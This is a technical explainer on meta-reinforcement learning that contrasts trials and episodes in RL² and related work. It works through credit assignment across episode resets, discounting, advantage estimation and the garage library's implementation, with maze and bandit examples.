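# Trials spanning several episodes in meta-reinforcement learning

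## What is a trial, and how does it differ from an episode?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the program across many different environments and aims to produce one that improves in a new environment after a few attempts, without further adjustment.

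RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", is one of the best-known methods of this kind. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) put a neural network into the same unfamiliar environment several times in a row. They called each attempt an *episode* and the whole series a *trial*. They let the network keep its memory between episodes, cleared it only at the end of a trial, and trained the network on the reward from the whole trial.

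The distinction matters because an action can slightly reduce reward in the current episode and increase it only in the next one. Training on the reward of single episodes discourages such an action, but training on the reward of the whole trial can encourage it.

### A maze that stays the same for two runs

In one test, Duan and colleagues placed an agent in a 5-by-5 maze with a hidden target. The agent navigates using only rendered images. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for each time step, and a further −0.001 for hitting a wall. It gets two runs of up to 250 steps each. Between runs, it returns to a starting position, but the walls and target stay where they were. A sensible agent therefore searches for the target in the first run and goes straight to it in the second.

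Most of the vocabulary of the field fits onto this picture.

The maze, with its layout, its target and its rules for reward, is a *task*. The formal name is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which one state follows another after a given action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states, usually with a time limit and a discount factor added. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent came to be there. (Strictly speaking the maze is a *partially observable* process, since the agent sees only what is in front of it. Duan and colleagues define their method for the simpler case and note that it carries over without conceptual changes.)

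A *policy* is the rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Here a neural network computes it. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state to termination. A *reset* then returns the environment to a starting state.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. A run that reaches the target after 20 steps without touching a wall has a return of 1 − 20 × 0.04 = 0.2, while one that takes 50 steps has a return of −1. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the value that Duan and colleagues used, a reward 50 steps away is multiplied by about 0.6.

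A plain feedforward network has no memory and computes its output only from the current input. A *recurrent network* also produces a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which it takes as input at the next time step along with the new input. The hidden state can therefore carry information from earlier steps. Training changes the network's weights, which are its parameters, slowly over very many runs, whereas the hidden state changes at every step, even when the weights are frozen.

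A reset acts on the environment, and whoever sets up the training decides separately whether it also wipes the hidden state. If it does, the second run through the maze starts with no information from the first; otherwise, the location of the target can carry over in the hidden state.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning scores single episodes

In the standard setting, there is one task, and the goal is a policy that maximizes expected return within an episode. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can reach this maximum by looking only at the current state. For example, if the maze never changes, a sufficiently trained policy encodes the route to the target in its weights and needs no record of earlier runs.

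In this setting, the training algorithm does the learning across episodes. Beck and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that takes in all the data gathered so far and outputs a policy. The algorithm may choose policies that sacrifice reward to explore. But a human designed the function, and it starts each new task with little or no prior knowledge. Duan and colleagues use Atari games to illustrate how much experience this can require. The best systems of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, which would take a person nearly 40 days of play without rest. The human player in the comparison had practised for two hours.

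Meta-reinforcement learning replaces all or part of the hand-designed function with a learned one, which requires a distribution of tasks. Beck and colleagues note that these tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or starting states. For example, Duan and colleagues trained on a thousand mazes with different walls and targets, and tested on a thousand others.

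Learning then happens in two loops. The *outer loop* is the slow training that changes the weights across many tasks, and the *inner loop* is the agent's fast adaptation to the current task. In the maze example, the agent can learn skills that apply to all mazes in the outer loop, such as how to search corridors without going round in circles, but it has to find the target's location in a particular maze in the inner loop.

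MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) and RL² build the inner loop differently. In MAML, the inner loop changes the network's weights by an ordinary gradient step, and the outer loop looks for initial weights from which such a step works well. In RL², the inner loop keeps the weights fixed and adapts only through the hidden state. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, count MAML as the first landmark of the gradient-based family and RL² as the first of the memory-based one.

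### RL², step by step

At the start of each round of training, the training program samples one task, here a maze, from the distribution. The program only needs to be able to sample, so nobody has to write down the probabilities. It then resets the hidden state to its initial value, so that nothing from the previous maze remains in it.

The trial then runs for n episodes (two in the maze experiment). Each episode begins from a new starting state drawn from the task's own distribution. At every time step, the network receives the current observation, the last action, the last reward, and a *termination flag*, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The very first step has no last action or reward, so the network receives placeholder values instead. The network uses these inputs and its previous hidden state to compute a new hidden state and the probabilities of the next action.

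The network needs the extra inputs because it has to act as a learning algorithm, and they are the data it learns from. An ordinary policy doesn't need its reward as an input, since the training algorithm uses the reward to update it. The inner loop can only get the reward through the network's inputs. When Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, removed the reward input from a very similar system, its performance on simple gambling problems fell to chance. The termination flag seems less essential. It marks a sudden jump back to a starting position as a reset rather than an ordinary move, which is useful in a maze, but Wang and colleagues did without it and in most of their experiments included a count of time steps as an input.

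When an episode ends, the environment resets but the hidden state carries over. Duan and colleagues also tried clearing part of the hidden state at every episode boundary, but this did no better, so they kept the simpler version.

After a batch of trials the outer loop changes the weights so as to raise the reward collected over whole trials. It can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization, which limits how far the policy may shift in one update, and Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains an estimate of future reward alongside the policy. In outline:

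```
initialize the weights θ
repeat until training ends:
    for each trial in the batch:
        draw a task M from the distribution p(M)
        h ← initial hidden state            # memory cleared here only
        a, r, d ← placeholder values
        for episode = 1, ..., n:
            s ← fresh starting state of M   # environment resets, h stays
            repeat:
                h ← network_θ(h, s, a, r, d)
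                draw an action a from policy_θ(h)
                carry out a in M; read off r, s, d
            until d = 1
    change θ to raise the expected discounted reward of a whole trial
```

After training, the last line no longer runs and the weights stay fixed. The line that updates h still runs, and any learning about a new maze happens there.

### The two objectives side by side

For episodes of T steps each, the quantities that training is supposed to maximize look like this:

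| Episode objective | Trial objective |
|---|---|
| $J_{\text{episode}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]$ | $J_{\text{trial}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]$ |

On the left, π is a policy for a single task, and the sum stops when the episode ends. On the right, θ denotes the weights of the recurrent network, the outer expectation averages over tasks, and the time index t continues through every reset until the n-th episode ends.

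Some arithmetic with the maze shows what the longer sum changes. Suppose that the agent, in its first run, has found a roundabout way to the target and is about to step onto it. Nearby is a side passage that might be a shortcut from the start. A look into it takes 5 extra steps and costs 0.20. If the passage is a shortcut, the second run will be 15 steps shorter, which saves 0.60. Under the episode objective the look is a pure loss, whatever the odds. Under the trial objective, and leaving discounting aside, it pays as soon as the chance of a shortcut is better than one in three. The hidden state must of course survive the reset, or the agent could make no use of what it found. (Writing the trial objective down also does not guarantee that a given training run optimizes it. That depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit across the reset.)

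In the trial objective that Beck and colleagues give for RL², the discount keeps accumulating across episode boundaries. If the first run through the maze uses all 250 of its steps and γ = 0.99, a reward on the first step of the second run counts for only about 8 percent of its face value when discounted to the start of the trial. Their general formula for meta-reinforcement learning instead discounts each episode separately and adds up the returns, so a second run weighs as much as a first. (It also allows objectives that leave out the first few episodes.) Beck and colleagues treat the two as the same objective "up to differences in the discounting", which is fair for a definition, but the difference is large when episodes are long.

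Duan and colleagues write that maximizing their objective is equivalent to minimizing *cumulative pseudo-regret*, roughly the total shortfall against the best that an agent could have expected had it known the task from the start. In the maze, most of that shortfall comes from the search, which the agent has to do once but doesn't have to repeat.

A trial can also be treated as one long episode in a larger environment. The state of this environment consists of the agent's position and the identity of the maze, but the agent cannot observe which maze it is in. A reset is then a transition that moves the agent but keeps the maze the same. Duan and colleagues trace this construction back to Feldbaum's work on control theory in 1960. Because it turns the trial into an ordinary, though partially observable, problem, an off-the-shelf training algorithm will do for the outer loop. A policy for such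 a problem should depend on the whole history, or on a summary of it such as the probabilities of the various mazes given everything observed so far. Of the policies that can use this information, the one with the highest expected trial return is the *Bayes-optimal policy*. Beck and colleagues describe RL² as a direct attempt to approximate it.

Running several episodes in the same task does not by itself make them a trial. Ordinary reinforcement learning often samples a group of episodes from the same task to judge which did better than average, but these episodes are independent, so nothing from one is available in another. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared standard training of language-model agents on 24 independent episodes per task with training on 8 trials of 3 episodes each, which kept the number of episodes per update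 the same. In the trials, each later episode was conditioned on the earlier ones, and its reward was also credited to the actions taken in them.

### Two papers, opposite words

RL², by Duan and colleagues, appeared in November 2016. That month Wang and colleagues at DeepMind independently published essentially the same scheme under the name "deep meta-reinforcement learning", and they mention that the RL² paper came out while they were finishing their own work. The main difference in emphasis they describe is that Duan's group concentrated on task distributions with little structure, such as random bandit problems, while Wang's group was interested in distributions with regularities that a learned algorithm could exploit.

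Wang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round. They call the whole stretch of interaction with one task an "episode", resetting the hidden state at its start, and they call each round within it a "trial".

Both groups studied *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A player chooses among several arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability, and tries to collect as much reward as possible in a limited number of pulls. Duan's group calls 100 pulls on the same set of arms one trial of 100 episodes, while Wang's group calls the same 100 pulls one episode of 100 trials.

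Each usage has its merits. Wang's "episode" is the unit the outer loop works with, one continuous run followed by a full reset of task and memory. Wang's "trial" comes from experimental psychology. In a 1949 study by Harry Harlow, which Wang et al. adapted for their network, a monkey chose between two objects, one of which covered food. The experimenter then shuffled the objects' positions and let the monkey choose again, for a set number of trials, before bringing out a new pair. After long practice, the monkeys guessed on the first trial with a new pair and chose correctly from then on. Duan's usage keeps the meaning "episode" has elsewhere in reinforcement learning. However, the abstract of the RL² paper says that animals learn new tasks "in just a few trials", which uses the psychologists' sense of the word rather than the one the paper later defines.

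Later authors differ on which usage to follow. Beck and colleagues follow Duan's and offer "lifetime" as a synonym for "trial". So do Jiang and colleagues. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) followed Wang's usage for a large agent that adapts to new tasks in a simulated 3D world. The team explains in a footnote that its naming reverses Duan's and that it chose this naming to fit with research on human behaviour.

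| | Whole series in one task | One round within the series |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | trial | episode |
| Wang and colleagues | episode | trial |
| Beck and colleagues | trial or lifetime | episode |
| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | episode | trial |
| Jiang and colleagues | trial | episode |

This report uses "trial" and "episode" as Duan does, even when describing work that swaps the two terms. The safest way to tell which usage an original paper follows is to find where the memory is cleared. For example, the Adaptive Agents paper says that "the memory of the agent is not reset at trial boundaries". This would contradict the definition of RL² if "trial" had Duan's meaning, but the paper uses "trial" for what Duan calls an episode, so both describe the same arrangement.

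### Forerunners

The idea that a recurrent network can learn while its weights stay fixed dates from well before 2016. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) showed it for supervised learning, where the correct answers come with the examples. They trained recurrent networks on sequences, each from a different mathematical function. At every step the network received a new argument and the correct result for the previous argument, and had to produce the result for the new one. If it had received the current result, it could have copied the answer. They reset the network after each sequence, much as RL² clears the hidden state after each trial.

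Hochreiter and colleagues compared network types on a set of simple logical functions. Only the Long Short-Term Memory, a recurrent network with cells that hold information over long stretches, succeeded. Its error rose sharply whenever a new function began and fell again after a few examples. A larger version could learn a new quadratic function of two variables from about 35 examples. They called the fixed training procedure the "supervisory" system and the network the "subordinate" system, which correspond to today's outer and inner loops.

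*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, a companion paper by the same three researchers (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), explains more explicitly that the weights represent a learning algorithm, while signals circulating in the network's loops store what it has learned about the current function. The paper builds on work on "fixed-weight" networks that goes back to Cotter and Conwell (1990).

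Wang and colleagues present their method as an extension of Hochreiter's to reinforcement learning, with the previous action and its reward replacing the previous correct answer. This change introduces a problem that the supervised version did not have. Hochreiter's network received the correct answer at every step, regardless of its output. A reward gives an agent information only about the action it took, so an agent that never enters the left-hand corridor gets no data about what is there. The network therefore has to learn how to gather information as well as how to use it, and gathering it can reduce the agent's reward.

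## When does training optimize return over the whole trial?

A network learns to give up reward for information only if training credits the later gain to the earlier action. Training programs estimate how a small change in the weights would change the return, and they differ in which rewards they include in that estimate. Most estimate some version of the *policy gradient*, so the derivation starts there.

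### The weight on each action

Take a single random choice first. A program draws x with probability p(x; θ) and receives a number f(x) in return. Differentiating the expected value gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=\sum_x f(x)\,\nabla_\theta p(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(x;\theta)\big],$$

because ∇p = p ∇log p. The right-hand side is an average, so a program can estimate it from samples: it draws x, looks at f(x), and shifts θ to make x more likely in proportion to f(x). The function f need not be smooth or even known. This is why the method works for an agent in an environment whose rules nobody has written down.

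*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) extended the formula to long chains of random draws and ordinary calculations. Its theorem multiplies the log-probability gradient of each random draw by the sum of all "downstream" costs (negative rewards), which are those the draw can influence. If the parameters also affect a cost through differentiable calculations alone, the theorem adds the derivative along that path. In reinforcement learning the environment produces the rewards, so usually only the terms with downstream sums remain.

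For a trial of n episodes with T steps each, and leaving discounting aside for now, the result is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{trial}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\left(\underbrace{\sum_{t'=t}^{T-1}r_{i,t'}}_{\text{rest of this episode}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}\sum_{t'=0}^{T-1}r_{j,t'}}_{\text{later episodes}}\right)\right].$$

Here a_{i,t} is the action at step t of episode i, and h is everything the policy can read at that step, namely the current observation and its memory. Rewards from before the action are left out because the action cannot change them.

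Training on episode return uses the same formula as training on return over the whole trial, but without the sum over later episodes. The network, its memory and the sampled experience can be identical under both objectives, so it is impossible to tell from the architecture alone which one the policy was trained on.

Jiang and colleagues use this two-part weight for their language-model agents, with one discount for steps within an episode and another (0.6 by default) for each later episode.

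### When the later episodes drop out

The sum over later episodes can be present in the formula and still have no effect on average. Hold h fixed, and write Q_later(h, a) for the expected reward from all later episodes after action a. Averaged over the actions that the policy might take, the later-episode part of the gradient is

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\;Q_{\text{later}}(h,a).$$

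If Q_later is the same for every action, it moves in front of the sum as a constant. What remains is the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities, which is zero, since probabilities always add up to 1. So later episodes shape an action only as far as their expected reward *differs* between the available actions, and only if the training program includes that reward in the first place. This gives three conditions:

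1. *Carry-over*: something that the action affects reaches the later episodes, through the policy's memory or through the environment.
2. *Credit*: the training program includes later episodes' rewards in the weight on the action.
3. *Relevance*: what reaches the later episodes still makes a difference to reward there.

In RL², the environment resets completely, so the hidden state is the only carrier. Elsewhere the environment can do the carrying. If a household robot leaves a cupboard open and nobody closes it before the next run, the robot's action has reached the next episode even if its memory is blank. (*Context swapping*, which moves agents between environments so that none of them meets the effects of its own earlier actions, breaks this link on purpose.)

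Relevance fails if every episode uses a new maze. Even if the agent remembers exactly where the last target was, the next one is somewhere else. Relevance also depends on the policy, since a memory that the policy doesn't use doesn't affect reward.

Credit is the easiest condition to overlook, as the history of MAML shows. After MAML's gradient step, the updated weights carry over what the early episodes revealed, and the task stays the same, so carry-over and relevance both hold. The full gradient has two terms. The first improves the updated policy given the early experience, and the second makes early trajectories more likely if they led to a good update. As *MAME* (2019) explains, MAML kept only the first term. It therefore trained policies to adapt quickly when they have useful experience, but not to collect that experience.

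*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restored the missing term in a method called E-MAML. The term multiplies the log-probability of the early actions by the return *after* the update, and leaves out the reward of the early trajectory. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rothfuss and colleagues later found that the original MAML implementation did not learn a good exploration strategy. E-MAML did better but had difficulty assigning credit to individual actions. ProMP, the method Rothfuss and colleagues developed, also included the term, though *MAME* reports that its gradient estimates still had high variance.

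That variance explains why much standard software leaves later episodes out of the return. When episodes are independent, the later-episode term averages to zero and would only add noise, so cutting the return at the end of each episode is correct. The same cutoff causes problems when someone reuses the software for trials, where episodes are not independent.

### A safe option and an unknown one

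A small example illustrates all three conditions. An agent makes one choice per episode, and a trial has two episodes. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown option gives a reward of either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and that reward stays fixed for the whole trial.

In a single episode, the safe option is better because its reward is 0.6, while the unknown option's reward is 0.5 on average. But an agent that tries the unknown option first can choose it again if the reward is 1 and switch to the safe option if the reward is 0. Its average reward in the second episode is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so its average return over the trial is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, compared with 1.2 for choosing the safe option twice.

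Let p be the probability that the policy tries the unknown option first, and c the cross-episode discount, the factor that scales down the second episode's reward. If the second choice is always the best one given what the agent knows, then

$$J(p)=p\,(0.5+0.8c)+(1-p)(0.6+0.6c),\qquad \frac{dJ}{dp}=-0.1+0.2c.$$

The −0.1 is the loss from trying in the first episode, and the 0.2 is the gain from knowing the answer in the second. Training raises p when c = 1 but lowers it when c = 0, which is the same as training on episode return. The loss and the discounted gain balance at c = 0.5, so safe play is the best plan when the cross-episode discount is below 0.5, even though the program counts both episodes.

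The table lists the best plan for each combination of memory, task and objective, with c = 1 for the trial objective. The numbers are the expected total reward over both episodes.

| Memory at the reset | Payoff of the unknown option | Trained on episode return | Trained on trial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | fixed for the trial | safe, safe: 1.2 | **unknown, then the better option: 1.3** |
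| kept | redrawn each episode | safe, safe: 1.2 | safe, safe: 1.2 |
| cleared | fixed for the trial | safe, safe: 1.2 | safe, safe: 1.2 |
| cleared | redrawn each episode | safe, safe: 1.2 | safe, safe: 1.2 |

Only one cell out of eight rewards trying the unknown option.

What the agent learns in one episode may be only partly relevant to the next. Suppose the unknown option keeps its payoff with probability q and otherwise draws a new one. Without discounting, trying it first gives a higher expected return over two episodes only if q is above 0.6. Longer trials favor exploration, because the agent gives up expected reward once and can use the information in every later episode. If the payoff stays fixed, moving from two episodes to three lowers the break-even discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.37. Over ten undiscounted episodes, trying the unknown option first has an expected return of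 7.7, compared with 6.0 for always choosing the safe option.

The 0.8 in the derivative above assumes that the policy already uses what it learned in the first episode. An untrained policy that picks at random in the second episode earns 0.55 there after either first choice. Its first choice has no effect on later reward, so the full trial gradient on p is −0.1, exactly as under episode return. Even if the policy has learned to play safe after a failure and after a safe first choice, it must repeat a success more than half the time before trying becomes worthwhile. The policy therefore has to learn to use information before it has an incentive to gather it, and until then training pushes it away from the option it needs to learn about. A training run can get stuck with a policy that plays safe in both episodes, even though the objective favours exploration.

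### Termination flags and value estimates

Training programs usually take the sum of later rewards, subtract a *baseline* (an estimate of the reward expected from the current situation), and weight the action by the difference, called the *advantage*. Schulman and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, and note that it generally reduces the noise substantially.

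A common recipe is *generalized advantage estimation*. Let V(h) be the estimated future reward, and let d be 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. The program works backwards through the data:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma(1-d_t)\,V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda(1-d_t)\,A_{t+1}.$$

The number δ measures how much better a step turned out than estimated. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between using actual later rewards (λ = 1) and using the value estimate one step ahead (λ = 0).

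The factor 1 − d appears in both formulas and sets everything after the end of an episode to zero. In the two-option example, trying the unknown option is then credited with 0.5 and playing safe with 0.6. Training therefore optimizes episode return, even though the hidden state survives the reset, the payoff is still fixed, and the network receives all the right inputs.

The open-source library ProtoMotions has an advantage function of this kind that takes such flags as an argument, with 1.0 meaning "episode ended". The equivalent function in the SwarmRL library leaves out the next-step value at the last step of whatever sequence it receives, so credit crosses episode resets only if the user passes in a whole trial rather than one episode at a time. Both functions are correct for ordinary episodes.

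An RL² program needs two separate flags. The flag that the network receives as input should be 1 at every reset, while the flag in the advantage formula should be 1 only at the end of the trial. This fits Beck and colleagues' view of a trial as one long episode in which a reset is just another transition.

Even with the flags set correctly, the value estimate can keep the first choice from getting credit for its effect on the second episode. If λ = 0 in the two-option example, the weight on the first choice is its own payoff plus the estimated value at the start of the second episode, minus the baseline. If V takes the memory as input, and the second choice is a good one, this estimate is 1 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, so it averages 0.8 after trying. If V takes only the current observation, the estimate is the same whatever happened in the first episode, and the advantage of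 trying disappears. With λ = 1, the same estimate would be harmless, because the sum includes the actual rewards of the second episode.

Duan and colleagues also used a recurrent network for the baseline, which gave it access to the history. This access mattered more in the bandit problems and small random tasks than in the mazes. In the bandit problems and small random tasks, they set λ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, so a prediction error three steps after an action entered that action's advantage with a weight of 0.297³, or about 2.6 percent. Nearly all the credit for finding a good arm therefore had to come through the value estimate, which would rise once the network's memory held the discovery. In the mazes they set λ = 0.99, and the direct weight after 52 steps was still about 35 percent.

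The targets for fitting V also matter. If they are returns that stop at the reset, and λ is small, the last action of an episode still gets credit for the next episode, but earlier actions get hardly any.

### How much the next episode counts

Ordinary discounting reduces the weight of later episodes even without a flag. The table extends the earlier figure of 8 percent, for γ = 0.99 and 250 steps, to three discount factors and four episode lengths. Each entry is the weight of a reward that arrives exactly one episode later.

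| Discount per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 250 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 0.997 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The break-even value of 0.5 from the two-option example implies a limit on episode length. Suppose each episode is longer but starts with the same choice, which is rewarded immediately, and nothing else earns reward. At γ = 0.99, trying the unknown option gives a higher discounted return only if episodes are shorter than 69 steps. With 100-step episodes, playing safe twice maximizes the discounted return, even for a policy with perfect memory and full credit assignment across the reset. For exploration to be the better choice in 250-step episodes, γ would have to exceed about 0.9972.

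The weight on a later run depends on how many steps the agent actually takes before reaching it. In the small mazes, the first successful run of Duan and colleagues' best agent took about 52 steps on average. Measured from the start of such a run, the second run begins with a weight of 0.59. A slower first run delays the second and makes whatever the agent learns for it less valuable. Actions near the end of a run are also closer to the next run, so the same information can be worth gathering late in a run but not early on.

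A separate cross-episode discount avoids this dependence on length. The formula of Jiang and colleagues gives the next episode's return the same weight for every action in the current episode, regardless of how many steps remain before the next episode begins. This lets a designer discount steps within an episode strongly and later episodes only a little, or the reverse.

Their gradient estimate does not exactly match their written objective, though. The objective multiplies the third episode's return by 0.6² = 0.36, but the estimate weights the third episode's own actions as if the trial started there. Omitting this outer factor is common in policy gradient training. Here it gives actions in later episodes a stronger training signal than the objective implies.

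*MAGE* (2026), another method for language-model agents, uses a return modelled on that of Jiang's group, with a within-episode part and a cross-episode part. Jiang's group adds up the discounted *episode* returns of later episodes, but the formula in *MAGE* adds up their discounted *full* returns, which already include the episodes after them. As a result, an episode two resets away is counted twice, and one three resets away is counted four times. With a discount of 0.6, the next three episodes get weights of 0.6, 0.72 and 0.86, compared with 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22 in the formula of Jiang's group. If the training code follows the printed formula, any discount above one half gives distant episodes more weight than near ones.

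### What gradients through memory can train

Even when returns are cut off at the reset, the episodes remain linked through the hidden state. The probability of an action in the second episode depends on this state, which the network computed through differentiable operations that began in the first episode. *Backpropagation through time*, the standard way to train recurrent networks, carries gradients back through these operations. When a reward in the second episode makes an action there more likely, the update also changes the computations that stored useful information in memory during the first.

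Under episode return, with the hidden state kept and gradients flowing through it, training can still teach the network what to store. It does not teach the network to choose first-episode actions for their benefit to the second episode, because those actions are sampled and no derivative passes through sampling. Schulman and colleagues describe such a path as "blocked" by the sampled variable, and *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a sampling operation as zero. The later effects of a sampled action can train the network to choose that action only through the action's log-probability term, multiplied by the later reward, and cutting the return at the reset removes this term.

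In the two-option example, a policy trained this way would learn to remember whether the unknown option paid and to choose it again if it did, as long as it sometimes tried the option by chance. Meanwhile, training would push its first choice toward the safe option. The result is a policy that can use information but has no incentive to seek it. (The weights are shared, so learning to store something may also change how the network acts in the first episode. But nothing in the update steers that change toward higher reward in the second.)

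*Truncated backpropagation* causes roughly the opposite problem. Backpropagating through a trial of thousands of steps takes a lot of memory, so many programs split the sequence into chunks. They pass the hidden state's values from one chunk to the next but stop the derivatives at the boundary. If the first episode lies in an earlier chunk than the second, the second episode's reward no longer trains what the network stores during the first. Actions in the first episode can still get credit for that reward, because the program computes returns separately from derivatives. The policy can therefore get credit for exploring without being directly trained to remember what it finds.

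How much damage this does depends on the task. A network that learns to retain information within chunks may also retain it across their boundaries. But if it stores nothing useful, the later reward does not depend on the earlier action, so there is no incentive to explore.

| Link to the later episode | What it can train | What cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| derivatives through the hidden state | what the network stores | clearing the hidden state; truncated backpropagation |
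| later reward credited to a sampled action | which actions the policy takes | returns or value estimates that stop at the reset; strong discounting |
| later reward credited to sampled text | which notes the model writes | the same |

When a language model writes notes after one attempt and reads them in the next, the notes should be treated like actions, because the model samples each word from a probability distribution. The gradient of the next attempt's reward can reach the computations that read the notes, but it can't pass back through the sampled words to the computations that wrote them. To improve the notes for later use, training has to credit them with later reward, as Jiang and colleagues do when they train the model's reflections on the next episode's reward.

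A transformer that processes the whole trial as one sequence is a mixed case, because its later positions use activations from earlier positions, and derivatives can flow through those activations. These derivatives train how the model encodes the earlier text, but not which text it produces.

### Resets and returns in garage

Most of these details are visible only in code. The open-source reinforcement learning library garage implements RL², and a reader can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the library's 2020 version.

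As the method requires, garage's RL² module resets the policy once at the start of a trial and then runs several episodes (two by default), resetting only the environment before each. After sampling, the module computes a separate discounted return for each episode and attaches it to the data. This could wrongly suggest that garage trains on episode return, as could the average return in the training log, which is also taken over single episodes.

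The module then joins the episodes of each trial into one sequence and passes it to the policy optimizer. According to the garage documentation, "returns and advantages are calculated across the rollout", where the rollout is this joined sequence. This matches the code of the general optimizer, garage's *Natural Policy Gradient Optimization* module, which recalculates advantages from the joined rewards. When it fits the baseline, it also overwrites the stored returns with new ones that continue across the resets. The RL² version inherits from this optimizer and fits the baseline before it updates the policy.

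The advantage function in garage's *Tensor utility functions for tensorflow* takes no termination flag and sets the next-step value to zero only at the end of the padded sequence. Actions therefore get credit for rewards that come after a reset, and the discount, 0.99 per step by default, continues to compound across resets. Because λ is 1 by default, this credit includes the actual rewards of later episodes even if the value estimate is poor.

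A programmer can check whether credit crosses a reset in code that uses generalized advantage estimation without reading all of it, but has to test two routes. To test the direct route, the programmer sets λ to 1, adds 1 to a reward in the second episode of a recorded trial, and recomputes the first episode's advantages with the value estimates held fixed. If those advantages change, later rewards reach the earlier actions, and the size of the change shows the discount. To test the route through the value estimate, the programmer sets λ to 0, restores the reward, and raises the value estimate at the start of the second episode. If the advantage of the first episode's last action changes, credit can cross that way too. Credit stops at the reset only if neither test has any effect. Both tests have to use the advantages before normalization, because garage, like many libraries, rescales them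 across the batch by default, so changing one number can change advantages throughout the batch.

Neither check would catch a problem with how information carries over between episodes. After each step, garage's RL² wrapper appends the last action, the reward and the termination flag to the next observation, as the method prescribes. But the wrapper's reset function sets all three to zero, and it runs before every episode, including those in the middle of a trial. The first input of the second episode therefore lacks the final reward of the first. Unless the general sampling routine calls the policy once more after an episode's last step, the policy never receives that reward or a termination flag of 1.

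Losing that step hardly matters for the simulated running robot that garage's documentation uses as its example, because the robot earns reward at every step. In the maze, the missing step is the one that gives the +1 for reaching the target, although the agent may still remember what it saw on the way. In the two-option example, every episode is a single step, so the policy would never learn what reward the unknown option gave. The best plan would still be to choose the safe option twice, even though the advantages would be carried correctly across the reset.

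## What does a policy trained on trial return learn to do?

If the training code keeps memory across resets, counts later rewards toward earlier actions, and keeps each trial within one task, then the theory of decisions under partial information exactly describes the best policy for trial return. Experiments have to show whether a trained network reaches that policy.

### The task as a hidden variable

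If a trial counts as one long, partially observable episode, as in the first section, the hidden part is the identity of the task. The agent can still keep a *belief state*, which here means a probability for each task that it might be facing. The belief starts out as the task distribution p(M). After each step, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(M)\;\propto\;b_t(M)\,P_M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,P_M(r_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

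Each observation shifts the agent's belief toward the tasks that made it likely. In a bandit whose arms have payout probabilities drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the number of successes and failures on each arm determines the belief. These counts are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the rest of the history would not help the agent choose better.

Once the belief counts as part of the state, nothing relevant is hidden any more. The result, as Beck and colleagues describe it, is a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, whose states are pairs of an ordinary state and a belief. With m steps left in the trial, and leaving discounting aside, the value of the best policy satisfies

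$$V_m(s,b)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+V_{m-1}(s',b')\;\big|\;s,b,a\,\big],\qquad V_0=0.$$

If the step ends an episode, s′ is a new starting state, while b′ carries on from b. An action therefore affects both where the agent is and what it knows, and both matter later. Feldbaum's theory is called *dual control* because, as Duan and colleagues explain, the controller steers both the state and the estimate of the state. Feldbaum noted that dynamic programming, which solves such equations backwards from the last step, could find the solution in principle but was usually impractical.

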